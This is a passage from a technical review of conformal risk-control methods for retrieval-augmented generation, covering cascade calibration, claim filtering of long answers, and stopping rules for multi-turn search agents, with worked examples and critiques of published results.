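BalanceRAG met the error limit and returned more correct answers than stage-by-stage calibration in all three cases. The "none" for stage-by-stage calibration on SQuAD may exaggerate the difference. If no threshold for direct answers is acceptable, a stage-by-stage method can still send every question to RAG, as the published pseudocode appears to do, and this should have given a result close to that of RAG alone.

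The column for RAG on every question shows final-answer calibration with a frozen retriever. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, this simpler method returned more correct answers than BalanceRAG with almost every model and error limit. On TriviaQA, BalanceRAG usually did better with six of the eight models, but not with the two newest, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. How much retrieval helps probably explains much of the difference between datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval cut the error rate before calibration from 31.9% to 12.0% on SQuAD, but only from 20.2% to 14.8% on TriviaQA. Where retrieval helps a lot, always retrieving is the better choice for a team that mainly wants correct answers.

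Moving the testing budget across the grid allows more questions to be accepted than the union bound does. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 10% error limit and 500 random splits, BalanceRAG accepted 71.8% of questions with an average error rate of 8.9%, and its test error was within the limit in 94.2% of splits. The union bound accepted 51.9%, with an average error rate of 7.8%, and met the limit in every split. A third method used no statistical correction and chose the pair that accepted the most answers while keeping calibration error below 10%. It accepted 81.2% of questions but met the limit in only 40.2% of splits.

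BalanceRAG also reduces retrieval. On TriviaQA with a 15% error limit, Llama 3.1 8B answered 59% of questions directly. A second limit can restrict how often the system uses RAG, and Jia and colleagues report that it held in every setting. But their figures count only accepted RAG answers. The routing rule sends every question without an accepted direct answer to RAG, including those on which the system later abstains. With Llama 3.2 3B and a 20% limit on RAG use, the system accepted direct answers to 53.2% of questions and RAG answers to 12.8%. It must have run retrieval for the 46.8% without accepted direct answers, which is more than twice the limit.

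The reported reductions in tokens and memory also leave out the computation needed for the uncertainty scores. With the default score, the model samples 20 answers even to a question it answers directly, so the total reduction depends on whether a team can find a score that takes less computation.

Changing the correctness test can reverse which route is more reliable. Jia and colleagues' default test counts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.7. When Qwen3-14B judged the TriviaQA answers instead, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 12.8% without retrieval and 26.9% with it. BalanceRAG can recalibrate for either test, but each guarantee applies only to the test used in that calibration.

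### Cascades and serial pipelines

The risks of the stages combine differently in a cascade than in a serial pipeline. In BalanceRAG, which is a cascade, one stage answers each question, and later stages run only if earlier ones abstain. In a serial pipeline such as TRAQ, the retriever and the generator both contribute to every answer.

Suppose a cascade handles 100 questions, and its first stage returns 4 wrong answers and its second stage 3. The total is exactly 7, because at most one stage answers each question. In a serial pipeline, both stages can fail on the same question, so the sum of their risks is only an upper bound on the total risk. In BalanceRAG, the direct and RAG routes form a cascade, while retrieval and generation within the RAG route are serial.

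*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this addition in a method called CompCRC. The risks add up only if each stage's errors are measured as a share of all questions, not just of those it accepted. A stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong therefore contributes 2% to the system's risk, not 20%.

CompCRC gives each stage a share α_k of the error budget and checks the chosen thresholds on fresh questions. A stage that returns m wrong answers to n of these questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α_k. The cascade is used only if every stage passes. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with a total budget of 0.45, the first stage had a share of 0.263. It passed with 81 wrong answers to 318 questions, since 82/319 = 0.257. With a total budget of 0.30 and different thresholds, the third stage passed, but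 the first two failed with values about 2 and 2.6 times their shares. A single check of the whole cascade wouldn't have shown which stages failed.

The drawback of this diagnosis is that one stage can't use another's spare budget, even though the risks add exactly. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the three checked values added up to 0.182, well below the total budget of 0.25. The cascade still failed because its third stage returned 11 wrong answers to 384 questions, one more than its share of the budget allowed.

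Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three language models in order of price, without retrieval. The main results use a budget of 0.45, which permits wrong answers to almost half of all questions. Costs are relative to a simple routing method:

| Dataset | CompCRC: accuracy | CompCRC: cost | Single overall check: accuracy | Single overall check: cost | Middle model alone: accuracy | Middle model alone: cost |
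|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 82.0% | 1.20 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 74.7% | 1.12 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 63.0% | 1.59 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

CompCRC was slightly more accurate than a cascade with one overall check, but the differences were only 2 to 6 answers on test sets of 300 questions each. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than CompCRC on all three datasets. The experiment shows that the checks can locate a weak stage, but it gives no reason to use this cascade.

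The guarantee also doesn't cover every answer the system returns. If no stage accepts an answer, the system returns its most confident one anyway, and if certification fails, it switches to a fallback system. Wrong answers of either kind don't count towards the risk. This hardly affected the main results, where only 3 of the 300 GSM8K questions reached the end of the cascade without an accepted answer. But a cascade that fails certification satisfies the guarantee by definition, however bad its fallback is.

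### Attributing errors in a serial pipeline

In a serial pipeline, both stages shape the same answer, so counting where the system accepted it can't separate their errors. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, separate them for numerical forecasts by running the second stage twice. One run uses the true intermediate value x, and the other uses the first stage's estimate of it, x̂. If y is the true outcome and f the second-stage model, the error has two parts:

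- Downstream part: R₂ = |y − f(x)|, the error that remains with a perfect first stage.
- Upstream part: ΔR₁ = | |y − f(x̂)| − |y − f(x)| |, the change in error when the estimate replaces the true value.

The final error is at most ΔR₁ + R₂. Suppose the true outcome is 100 and the second stage predicts 96 from the true intermediate value, so R₂ = 4. If it predicts 85 from the estimated value, then ΔR₁ = 11 and the final error is 15, equal to the sum. If it predicts 99 from the estimated value, then ΔR₁ = 3 and the sum is 7, but the final error is only 1 because the first stage's error cancels most of the second stage's.

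Zhang and colleagues build prediction intervals by adding a threshold for each part. If the parts are allowed to fail at rates c and d, coverage is at least 1 − c − d, again by the union bound. To recover some of the lost precision, they multiply the two thresholds by weights between 0 and 1, using statistical tests to find weights that give adequate coverage. If no weights pass, the method returns no interval, which may mean the models need retraining. On US used-car prices, an adaptive version maintained its coverage better than three other adaptive methods when prices jumped after 2020. Its intervals were wider, averaging 19.0 compared with 15.7 to 18.5 for the others.

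They did not test RAG, but the decomposition carries over in a simple form. The gold passages play the part of the true intermediate value, so a team can answer each calibration question twice, once from the gold passages and once from the retrieved ones:

| Answer from gold passages | Answer from retrieved passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No failure |
| Correct | Wrong | The retriever missed evidence or added distractors |
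| Wrong | Wrong | The generator fails even with good evidence, and retrieval may have failed too |
| Wrong | Correct | Another passage or the model's memory made up for the generator's failure |

Sampled answers vary between runs, so a team should repeat both runs before attributing a failure on any single question to a stage. Counts over the whole calibration set are more reliable. They show which stage causes the failures, which final-answer calibration alone can't do, without changing its threshold or using any of its error budget.

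## Filtering the claims in long answers

A set of alternative answers works for names and dates, but not for a page of text. If a biography contains ten facts and each has three plausible versions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible biographies. A set that reliably contained the correct one would be too long to read, and scoring them all would be impractical. Claim filtering instead keeps a single answer, splits it into separate statements and deletes those with weak support.

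Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced claim filtering and showed that it is a form of conformal prediction, because a vague statement stands for a set of more specific ones. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every possible birthplace in the state, including the correct one, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville. Deleting claims makes an answer vaguer, which enlarges the set. In tests without retrieval, filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that had no false claims from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

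### One answer with five claims

In a RAG system, claim filtering has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. A scoring function compares each claim with the retrieved passages. Here a higher score means better support, the reverse of a nonconformity score.
3. For each calibration question, an annotator marks which claims are supported. The question contributes the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or minus infinity if it has none.
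4. The threshold is the contribution of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below it.

An unsupported claim survives only if the new answer's own highest-scoring unsupported claim is above the threshold. By the usual rank argument, this happens with probability at most α, so

P(every retained claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a user asks about the 1954 film *A Star Is Born* and the answer contains the five claims below. The scores are invented, as are the thresholds of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.78 for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

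| Claim | Score | Supported? | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judy Garland starred in the film | 0.82 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| James Mason played opposite her | 0.76 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| George Cukor directed it | 0.64 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Garland won the Oscar for Best Actress for it | 0.58 | No | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| It was a remake of a 1937 film | 0.49 | Yes | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

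At the 80% target, the answer counts as a failure because of the Oscar claim, although three of its four remaining claims are supported. The 90% target removes that claim. The 95% target also removes the James Mason claim, which may be what the user wanted to know. If this were a calibration question, it would contribute a score of 0.58, and its other four scores would not affect the threshold.

### Why filters delete so much

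Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, criticise this dependence on one claim per answer. A scoring error on a single false claim can raise the threshold and remove many true claims from other answers. Their method estimates the probability that each claim is true, sorts the claims from most to least probable, and keeps them while the running product of their probabilities stays above a calibrated threshold.

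If the first four claims about the film had estimated probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the running products would be 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.67. If the fourth claim were the first false one, the answer would contribute a score of 0.67, ignoring a randomised step at the boundary. The score still depends on the highest-ranked false claim, but now also on the claims ranked above it.

A better score can reduce the loss of true claims, but filtering to a strict target may still remove nearly everything. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering at a 90% target deleted almost the whole answer. Their method lowers the target for each question so that about 70% of the claims survive, and reports the lowered target to the user, which was 63% for the shingles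 answer. This is more useful than a nearly empty answer, but it doesn't suit a medical or legal system that must meet a fixed error limit.

The deletions also leave gaps in the text, so many systems have a language model rewrite the remaining claims as a paragraph. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the rewriting can introduce false claims again. The guarantee covers the list of retained claims, so a team that wants it to cover the rewritten paragraph would have to check that paragraph as well.

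### Conformal-RAG

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted claim filtering to RAG. Their method, Conformal-RAG, scores claim c in an answer to question x by

R(c) = max(0, max over retrieved passages d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)),

where sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. A claim scores well if at least one passage is close to both the question and the claim. For the claim about James Mason, a passage on the 1954 film might have similarities of 0.95 to the question and 0.80 to the claim, giving 0.76. A biography of Mason with similarities of 0.50 and 0.90 gives only 0.45, so the claim's score is 0.76.

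This score requires no extra calls to a language model, but it measures whether a passage and a claim share a topic more than whether the passage supports the claim. A passage stating that Garland was nominated for an Oscar would probably be very similar to the false claim that she won one. The guarantee would still hold, but false claims with high scores raise the threshold, which removes true claims.

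The filter can also remove true claims that are less relevant to the question. One MedLFQA question asks how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The answer included the true statement that there is no exact wait time, but the filter deleted it because its score of 0.231 was below the 0.257 threshold for a 75% target. Feng and colleagues count this as a benefit because they consider the statement irrelevant, although a person asking "how soon" might well want to know it.

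Conformal-RAG can also calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as medical questions from one source. Each group then has its own guarantee, provided it has enough calibration questions and the group of each new question is known.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on FActScore (biographies), PopQA, HotpotQA and MedLFQA, a collection of five medical datasets. GPT-4o wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims. The baseline was Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, with answers and confidence scores produced without retrieval.

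Both methods met their overall targets, and Feng and colleagues report that Conformal-RAG kept up to 60% more claims than the baseline. On FActScore, at an 85% target, Conformal-RAG deleted 8.9% of claims and the baseline deleted 86.8%, so Conformal-RAG kept nearly seven times as many. This gap is larger than the reported 60%, which may refer only to the question-answering datasets.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from the new score, because retrieval also improves the answers before any filtering. If at least 90 of 99 calibration answers have no unsupported claims, the threshold for a 90% target is minus infinity and the filter deletes nothing. Feng and colleagues found that at lower targets the filter could keep essentially every claim. Applying both scores to the same RAG answers would separate the two effects.

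Scores that take more computation aren't necessarily better. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings of each claim against scores from a small model trained to judge whether a text entails a statement. The small model matched or beat the ratings on biographies while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Among the language models used for rating, larger ones weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

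### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

Requiring every retained claim to be supported is strict for a long answer, where one error among 30 claims counts as a complete failure. *CiteGuard*, presented at ICML in 2026, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of retained claims that are unsupported.

CiteGuard gives each claim a p-value for the hypothesis that it is unsupported. In the standard conformal construction, with m unsupported claims in the calibration data,

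p = (1 + number of those claims that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

A small p-value means that few unsupported claims score as well as the claim being tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure sorts the K claims by p-value, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/K, and accepts the first j claims. The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) version allows any dependence between the p-values, but divides each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

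With invented p-values for the five claims about the film and α = 0.10, the cut-offs are:

| Claim | p-value | BH cut-off | BY cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garland starred | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Mason played opposite her | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Cukor directed | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Garland won the Oscar | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Remake of a 1937 film | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

BH accepts the first four claims, including the false one about the Oscar, so 25% of the accepted claims in this answer are unsupported. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the 10% limit applies to the average over many answers. BY accepts only the first two claims.

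The two kinds of guarantee can differ widely. If each answer has ten retained claims, a false discovery rate of 10% allows one unsupported claim in every answer. A 90% guarantee that all retained claims are supported allows errors in only one answer in ten. The stricter guarantee implies the weaker one, because the share of unsupported claims is zero in at least 90% of answers and at most 100% in the rest, which averages to no more than 10%. The reverse doesn't hold, so CiteGuard's 10% and Conformal-RAG's 10% are not comparable.

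On FEVER and Natural Questions, CiteGuard reduced the false discovery rate from 28–31% to below 10% at α = 0.10, and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. These figures are plausible together. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported and the filter keeps 63 of the 70 supported ones. A 10% false discovery rate then allows it to keep at most 7 unsupported claims, so it must remove at least 23 of the 30, which a good scorer could do.

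The exact size of the reduction is less clear, because the paper's lay summary gives the final rate as "about 10%". With independent p-values, BH holds the false discovery rate to α times the share of unsupported claims, which here is about 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. A rate below 10% is consistent with this, but a rate close to 10% would be about three times the expected 3% and would suggest that the p-values were too small or that CiteGuard uses a less conservative version of BH.

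### Multi-hop and agentic retrieval

Two studies from autumn 2026 applied Conformal-RAG's score to systems that search more than once. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in September, a language model rewrites the query after each search, for up to three searches. In October, the same researchers tested a system that decides whether to search again, which Rehman and Yeh (2026) call agentic retrieval in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. The filter runs only after the last search, so it doesn't control when the system stops searching.

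The agentic system changes one part of the score. It compares a passage found by a follow-up search with the follow-up query, whereas Conformal-RAG compares every passage with the original question. This should help with questions like the one about Mason's university, where the useful passage looks unrelated to the original wording. Rehman and Yeh didn't compare the two versions directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

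Both studies used HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In the multi-hop study, 56% to 76% of answers had every claim supported before filtering, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but only 10% to 51% of answers still contained any claims.

The agentic results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions show the trade-off in detail. The table converts Rehman and Yeh's averages into approximate outcomes per 100 questions:

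| Target | No claims left | Claims left, all supported | Claims left, at least one unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 83 | 15 | 2 |

At the 95% target, the system gave a non-empty answer to only 17% of questions, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. The 80% target looks like a much better choice for most uses. It halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and leaves almost as many fully supported answers as before, though some are shorter. At the 95% target, the system gave non-empty answers to more questions on the other two datasets, 36% on HotpotQA and 51% on TriviaQA.

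### Why an empty answer counts as a success

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, and Mohri and Hashimoto's proof depends on counting it as correct. If every claim in a model's answer is false, a filter can avoid an error only by deleting them all, so no threshold would be safe for that question if the empty answer counted as an error. Cherian and colleagues likewise assume that abstaining has zero loss.

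The convention makes the reported success rate a sum of two very different outcomes:

P(success) = P(empty) + P(non-empty) × P(all claims supported, given non-empty).

At the 95% target, GPT-6 Luna's output contains no unsupported claim for about 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 98% of questions, but for most of these the user received no answer. The guarantee limits failures to 5% of all questions, so if only 17.2% receive an answer, up to 0.05/0.172 = 29% of those answers may contain an unsupported claim. A user who reads "95% guaranteed" beside an answer would probably expect far fewer.

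GPT-4o-mini came closer to this worst case in the multi-hop study. On Natural Questions at the 95% target, 96.4% of its answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.7% were non-empty. The reported rate of full support among the non-empty answers was 71.7%. The overall figures imply a rate of only 63%, because the 3.6% of answers that failed make up 37% of the non-empty ones. The difference probably arises because the 71.7% is an average that weights all test splits equally, however few non-empty answers each has.

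Raising the target from 85% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 46% to 10%, but the reported rate of full support among them fell slightly, from 74% to 72%. The overall success rate rose only because more answers were empty. This suggests that the similarity score did not separate supported claims from unsupported ones near the top of its range.

Chen and colleagues propose reporting, alongside the usual figure, the share of answers that are non-empty and the share of those that are fully supported. They also measure whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, since an answer reduced to "Judy Garland starred in the film" is non-empty but doesn't name her co-star. All three figures seem necessary for judging a filter. In their study, replacing true claims with plausible false ones pushed the success rate below its target.

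### Small samples and self-graded answers

The agentic study, like the multi-hop one, has only 60 questions for each combination of model and dataset and calibrates on 30, so at a 95% target the threshold is the largest calibration score. One unsupported claim with an unusually high score, or one labelling mistake, can remove every claim from most answers. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, moving from the second-largest score (the 92.5% target) to the largest cut the share of non-empty answers from 36% to 17%.

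The 89% figure is also imprecise. Only 17% of answers are non-empty, which is about five in each test half, and all 100 random splits reuse the same 60 questions.

In both studies, the model that wrote the answer also split it into claims and judged whether they were supported. A model that makes a mistake when writing may miss it when grading. If it labels an unsupported claim as supported, that claim no longer raises the threshold and can be counted as a success in the test data. The reported rates could then meet the target while the true rates do not. Using a different model as the verifier and having people check a sample of the labels would be a simple improvement.

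Verifiers can also wrongly reject good claims. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o with web search label claims as true, false or unverifiable, then checked the labels by hand. About 90% of the "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of the "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. This matters for claim filtering because only claims labelled as unsupported contribute calibration scores. If a verifier wrongly rejects many good claims, the threshold will be too high and the filter will delete more than it needs to. Human checking is therefore most valuable for the highest-scoring rejected claim in each calibration answer.

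### Support in the passages and truth

A claim can be supported by the retrieved passages and still be false. If a passage gives the wrong year for a film, an answer that repeats the year matches its source but is incorrect. A claim can also be true without support from the passages. For example, the model may correctly add from memory that *A Star Is Born* was a remake, even though no retrieved passage mentions the 1937 film. Fadeeva and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the passages and "factuality" to mean agreement with the facts.

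*Listen to the Context* (2025), which tests RAG on climate questions, uses a verifier that compares each claim with the retrieved passages to check faithfulness, and with evidence from the whole knowledge base to check factuality. The factuality check can catch a claim that relies on one outdated passage if other documents contradict it, but it can't catch an error repeated throughout the knowledge base.

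A conformal filter guarantees whichever property the calibration labels record. Mohri and Hashimoto judge claims against reference knowledge, so their guarantee covers truth to the extent that the reference is correct. CiteGuard tests whether the evidence supports each claim. In Conformal-RAG and the multi-hop study, the verifier receives both the reference answer and the retrieved passages, so a "supported" label can mix truth with support from the evidence. A team should decide which property it wants to guarantee before labelling, because changing the definition later requires new labels and a new threshold.

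Fadeeva and colleagues argue that truth matters more and that a correct claim from the model's memory shouldn't count as a hallucination. They estimate it from both routes:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

If a claim has an 80% chance of being faithful, and faithful claims are true 95% of the time and unfaithful ones 60%, the estimated probability that the claim is true is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. This estimate has no conformal guarantee, but a filter could use it as the claim score and calibrate on claims labeled true or false. For a legal or medical system that cites its sources, support is arguably a better target than truth, because readers can check a cited passage but not a model's memory. Such a system still depends on the accuracy of the documents it cites.

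## Dividing the error budget over repeated searches

The question "Which university did Judy Garland's co-star in *A Star Is Born* attend?" may take two searches, one to identify James Mason and one to find where he studied. Adaptive RAG systems and search agents handle such questions by searching, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. Splitting the error budget between two stages doesn't work here, because the number of stages varies by question. Each query also depends on earlier passages, so a passage about the 1976 remake could lead the system to search for Kris Kristofferson's university. Stopping too early can also cause an error, since a system that stops after one search doesn't retrieve Mason's biography.

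Agents often stop searching at the wrong time. In *HALT* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before a verifier judged its evidence complete on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2Wiki questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. Agents also search too much, and in *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one model could have skipped 27.7% of its searches. Changing the prompt may not help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when the prompt gave it permission to stop, but it did so regardless of the evidence.

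### Why 90% at every turn is not enough

Suppose a system calibrates a separate answer set with 90% coverage at each of three turns and stops at the first set with only one answer. Out of 100 questions, turn 1 returns a single wrong answer to questions 1–10, turn 2 to questions 11–20 and turn 3 to questions 21–30. Every other set contains two answers, one of them correct. Each turn covers 90 questions, but the system stops at all 30 wrong answers and so covers only 70 questions overall.

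This example follows a construction in Habib and Shihab's *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026), where coverage falls to 1 − Lα with L possible stopping points. They tested models that can answer from an early layer instead of running every layer, which raises the same problem. With a 90% target, separately calibrated sets covered only 81.4% of examples.

Their solution scores each candidate by its worst score so far and calibrates one threshold on the worst score over all layers. Candidates can then only drop out as the model goes deeper, so an early set always contains the final set and has at least as much coverage. Coverage rose to 90.1%, with an average of 1.41 labels per set, compared with 1.71 when splitting the budget equally between layers. The method seems a poor fit for search, because an answer that first appears after the second search would have the worst possible score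 for the first and could never enter the set.

A simpler solution is to fix the stopping rule in advance and calibrate only the final answer, as with any frozen pipeline. The searches can then depend on each other in any way. Robotics researchers use the same idea for multi-step plans. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) scores a whole sequence by its lowest confidence at any step, and *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates on sequences because each prompt depends on earlier decisions. Calibrating single steps can't replace this, because calibrated confidence at each step doesn't imply calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and they also found correlated step errors in real agent runs.

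A team can also test several complete stopping rules and keep those that pass. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses learn-then-test to do this for medical diagnosis. Each rule determines whether to accept a diagnosis, order another test or defer. The paper's results are exploratory because the researchers had already seen the labels.

### How MiCP decides when to stop

MiCP, which Zhou and colleagues published in April 2026, gives each turn its own error budget. It works as follows:

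1. The system retrieves ten Wikipedia passages and keeps those above a relevance threshold. This threshold aims to keep 90% of the gold passages that the searches can find. If several searches find the same gold passage, its best score counts in calibration.
2. The generator writes 15 answers from the kept passages. MiCP groups them by meaning and computes the normalised entropy of the groups, −Σ f log f / log 15, where f is each group's share of the answers. This is 0 if all 15 agree and 1 if all differ. A split of 10 and 5 gives 0.24.
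3. If the entropy is below that turn's threshold, the system stops. Otherwise it writes a new query and searches again, up to three times in total.
4. The final set contains every group so far whose share passes another calibrated threshold, plus "Can't Answer" if the system reached the last turn.

The entropy thresholds come from calibration questions for which no correct answer has appeared yet. With a 2% budget for a turn, about 2% of these questions have an entropy below the threshold. The budget therefore limits how often the system stops because its samples agree on a wrong answer.

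Zhou and colleagues give a second version of the stopping rule, in which the system stops when the largest group's share reaches the threshold. This is probably a slip, because with an entropy threshold of 0.10, the system would stop whenever 2 of the 15 samples agreed.

### A budget for three turns

The budgets must satisfy

u₁α₁ + u₂α₂ + u₃α₃ ≤ uα,

where α_t is the budget for turn t and u_t is the share of questions still active at that turn with no correct answer so far. On the right, u is the share of all questions for which no turn produces a correct answer.

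Suppose that α = 0.10 and that 200 of 1,000 questions never get a correct answer. The right-hand side is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. These invented budgets use all of it:

| Turn | Active questions | No correct answer so far | Turn budget α_t | u_t × α_t | Expected wrong stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 0.020 | 0.0080 | 8 |
| 2 | 800 | 240 (30%) | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 6 |
| 3 | 640 | 192 (30%) | 0.015 | 0.0045 | 2.9 |

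The constraint allows 20 wrong stops, but the expected number is about 17. The constraint is conservative because u₂ and u₃ are shares of the active questions, not of all 1,000.

The last turn's error budget seems wasted. A question that reaches this turn gets "Can't Answer" whether or not its entropy passes the threshold, so stopping there can't cause the error that the budget limits. Moving the 0.0045 to the first turn would raise that turn's budget from 0.020 to about 0.031 and let more questions stop early.

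### Checking the guarantee

MiCP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains a correct answer if the system sampled one, and "Can't Answer" if it didn't. For at most 20 of the 1,000 questions in the example, the system stops searching before a correct answer appears. A correct answer appears in time for at most 800 others, and the final threshold removes it for at most 10% of them, or 80. The total is therefore at most 100 failures.

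This count includes a case that the published proof does not address. The system may stop at turn 1 even though turn 2 would have produced the correct answer. The turn budget already covers this error, because no correct answer had appeared when the system stopped.

The retrieval error of 0.10 doesn't reduce final coverage to 80% because MiCP, unlike TRAQ, calibrates its answers on the filtered passages. If the filter removes a gold passage, the correct answer becomes rarer or disappears from the samples, and calibration adjusts the later thresholds to account for this. A stricter filter instead leads to larger sets or more "Can't Answer" labels.

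The passage filter's guarantee has the same weakness as that of the snippet filter Chakraborty and colleagues tested, because the proof assumes that gold passages pooled from all questions are exchangeable. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the filter keeps at least 90% of each question's gold passages on average, which doesn't follow if the number of gold passages varies between questions. Drawing one gold passage at random from each calibration question would fix both problems.

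The thresholds also share data, which is a more serious problem for final coverage. Zhou and colleagues use 300 separate questions to choose the turn budgets, but they appear to set the passage, entropy and answer thresholds on the same 300 calibration questions. The calibration answers then depend on a filter that those questions helped to set, which isn't true of a new question's answers. Habib and Shihab warn that making such choices on the final calibration labels breaks the simple exchangeability argument. The shares u and u_t are also estimates. If the true u is 20%, its estimate from 300 questions has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The loss of coverage is probably small, but the guarantee is only approximate. Splitting the calibration questions among the three thresholds would leave only 100 for each.

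Even an exact guarantee would average over all questions, so early answers could be much less reliable than the average. If only 40 of the 1,000 questions stop early, the 20 wrong stops that the guarantee permits could make up half of those 40, and none of their sets would include "Can't Answer". Angelopoulos and colleagues address this kind of problem by calibrating only on selected cases, here the questions that stop early. This works if the order of the data doesn't affect which cases are selected.

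### Turns, set sizes and cost

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive RAG on five datasets and a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with searches, on HotpotQA. The agent's coverage also met the target at nearly all permitted error rates. The table gives averages over error rates from 5% to 25%. Brackets show set sizes without early stopping, where every question takes three turns.

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B: turns | Qwen3.5-9B: set size | GPT-4o mini: turns | GPT-4o mini: set size |
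|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.56 | 10.8 (11.5) | 2.50 | 3.5 (2.7) |
| HotpotQA, ReAct | 2.52 | 11.9 (12.9) | 2.59 | 4.4 (3.8) |
| Natural Questions | 2.62 | 19.6 (21.2) | 3.00 | 5.8 (5.8) |
| TriviaQA | 2.53 | 5.6 (5.8) | 2.49 | 2.0 (2.0) |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 (42.0) | 2.87 | 19.6 (25.1) |
| 2Wiki | 1.78 | 7.3 (8.6) | 2.29 | 4.0 (4.2) |

With Gemma 2 9B included, early stopping saved about 13% of turns on average. Zhou and colleagues write that early stopping consistently made the sets smaller, but the sets grew in 5 of the 18 comparisons. The MuSiQue sets average 43.3 entries, which is far too large to use. At 15 answers per turn, 2.71 turns could supply only about 42 entries, counting the label, so the published turn counts and set sizes may not cover the same rounds.

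With a maximum of three turns, an average of 2.56 means that at least 56% of questions reached the last turn and got the "Can't Answer" label. GPT-4o mini never stopped early on Natural Questions, so every set there included the label, which makes it useless as a warning.

MiCP also saves computation only relative to a baseline that samples heavily. It needs 15 answers at every turn to decide whether to stop, or about 39 per question at the average of 2.6 turns, compared with 45 for three full turns. An ordinary agent writes one final answer. The method in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* wouldn't reduce the number of samples by stopping the sampling itself early, because its certified guarantee needs at least 53 samples at 95% confidence.

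### CAS and the size of each search

CAS (Conformalized Agentic Search; Zhu, Su and colleagues, August 2026) applies conformal methods to the training of a search agent. For each search, it converts the documents' similarity scores into shares that add up to 100%, then keeps the top documents until their combined share reaches a calibrated threshold, rather than keeping a fixed number.

Suppose the threshold is 85% and five documents have similarities of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. With the settings in *CAS*, their shares are 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%, so the agent gets the first two. If the similarities are 0.840, 0.838, 0.836, 0.834 and 0.832, the shares are 29%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 13%, so it gets four. CAS therefore returns more documents when their similarities are closer together.

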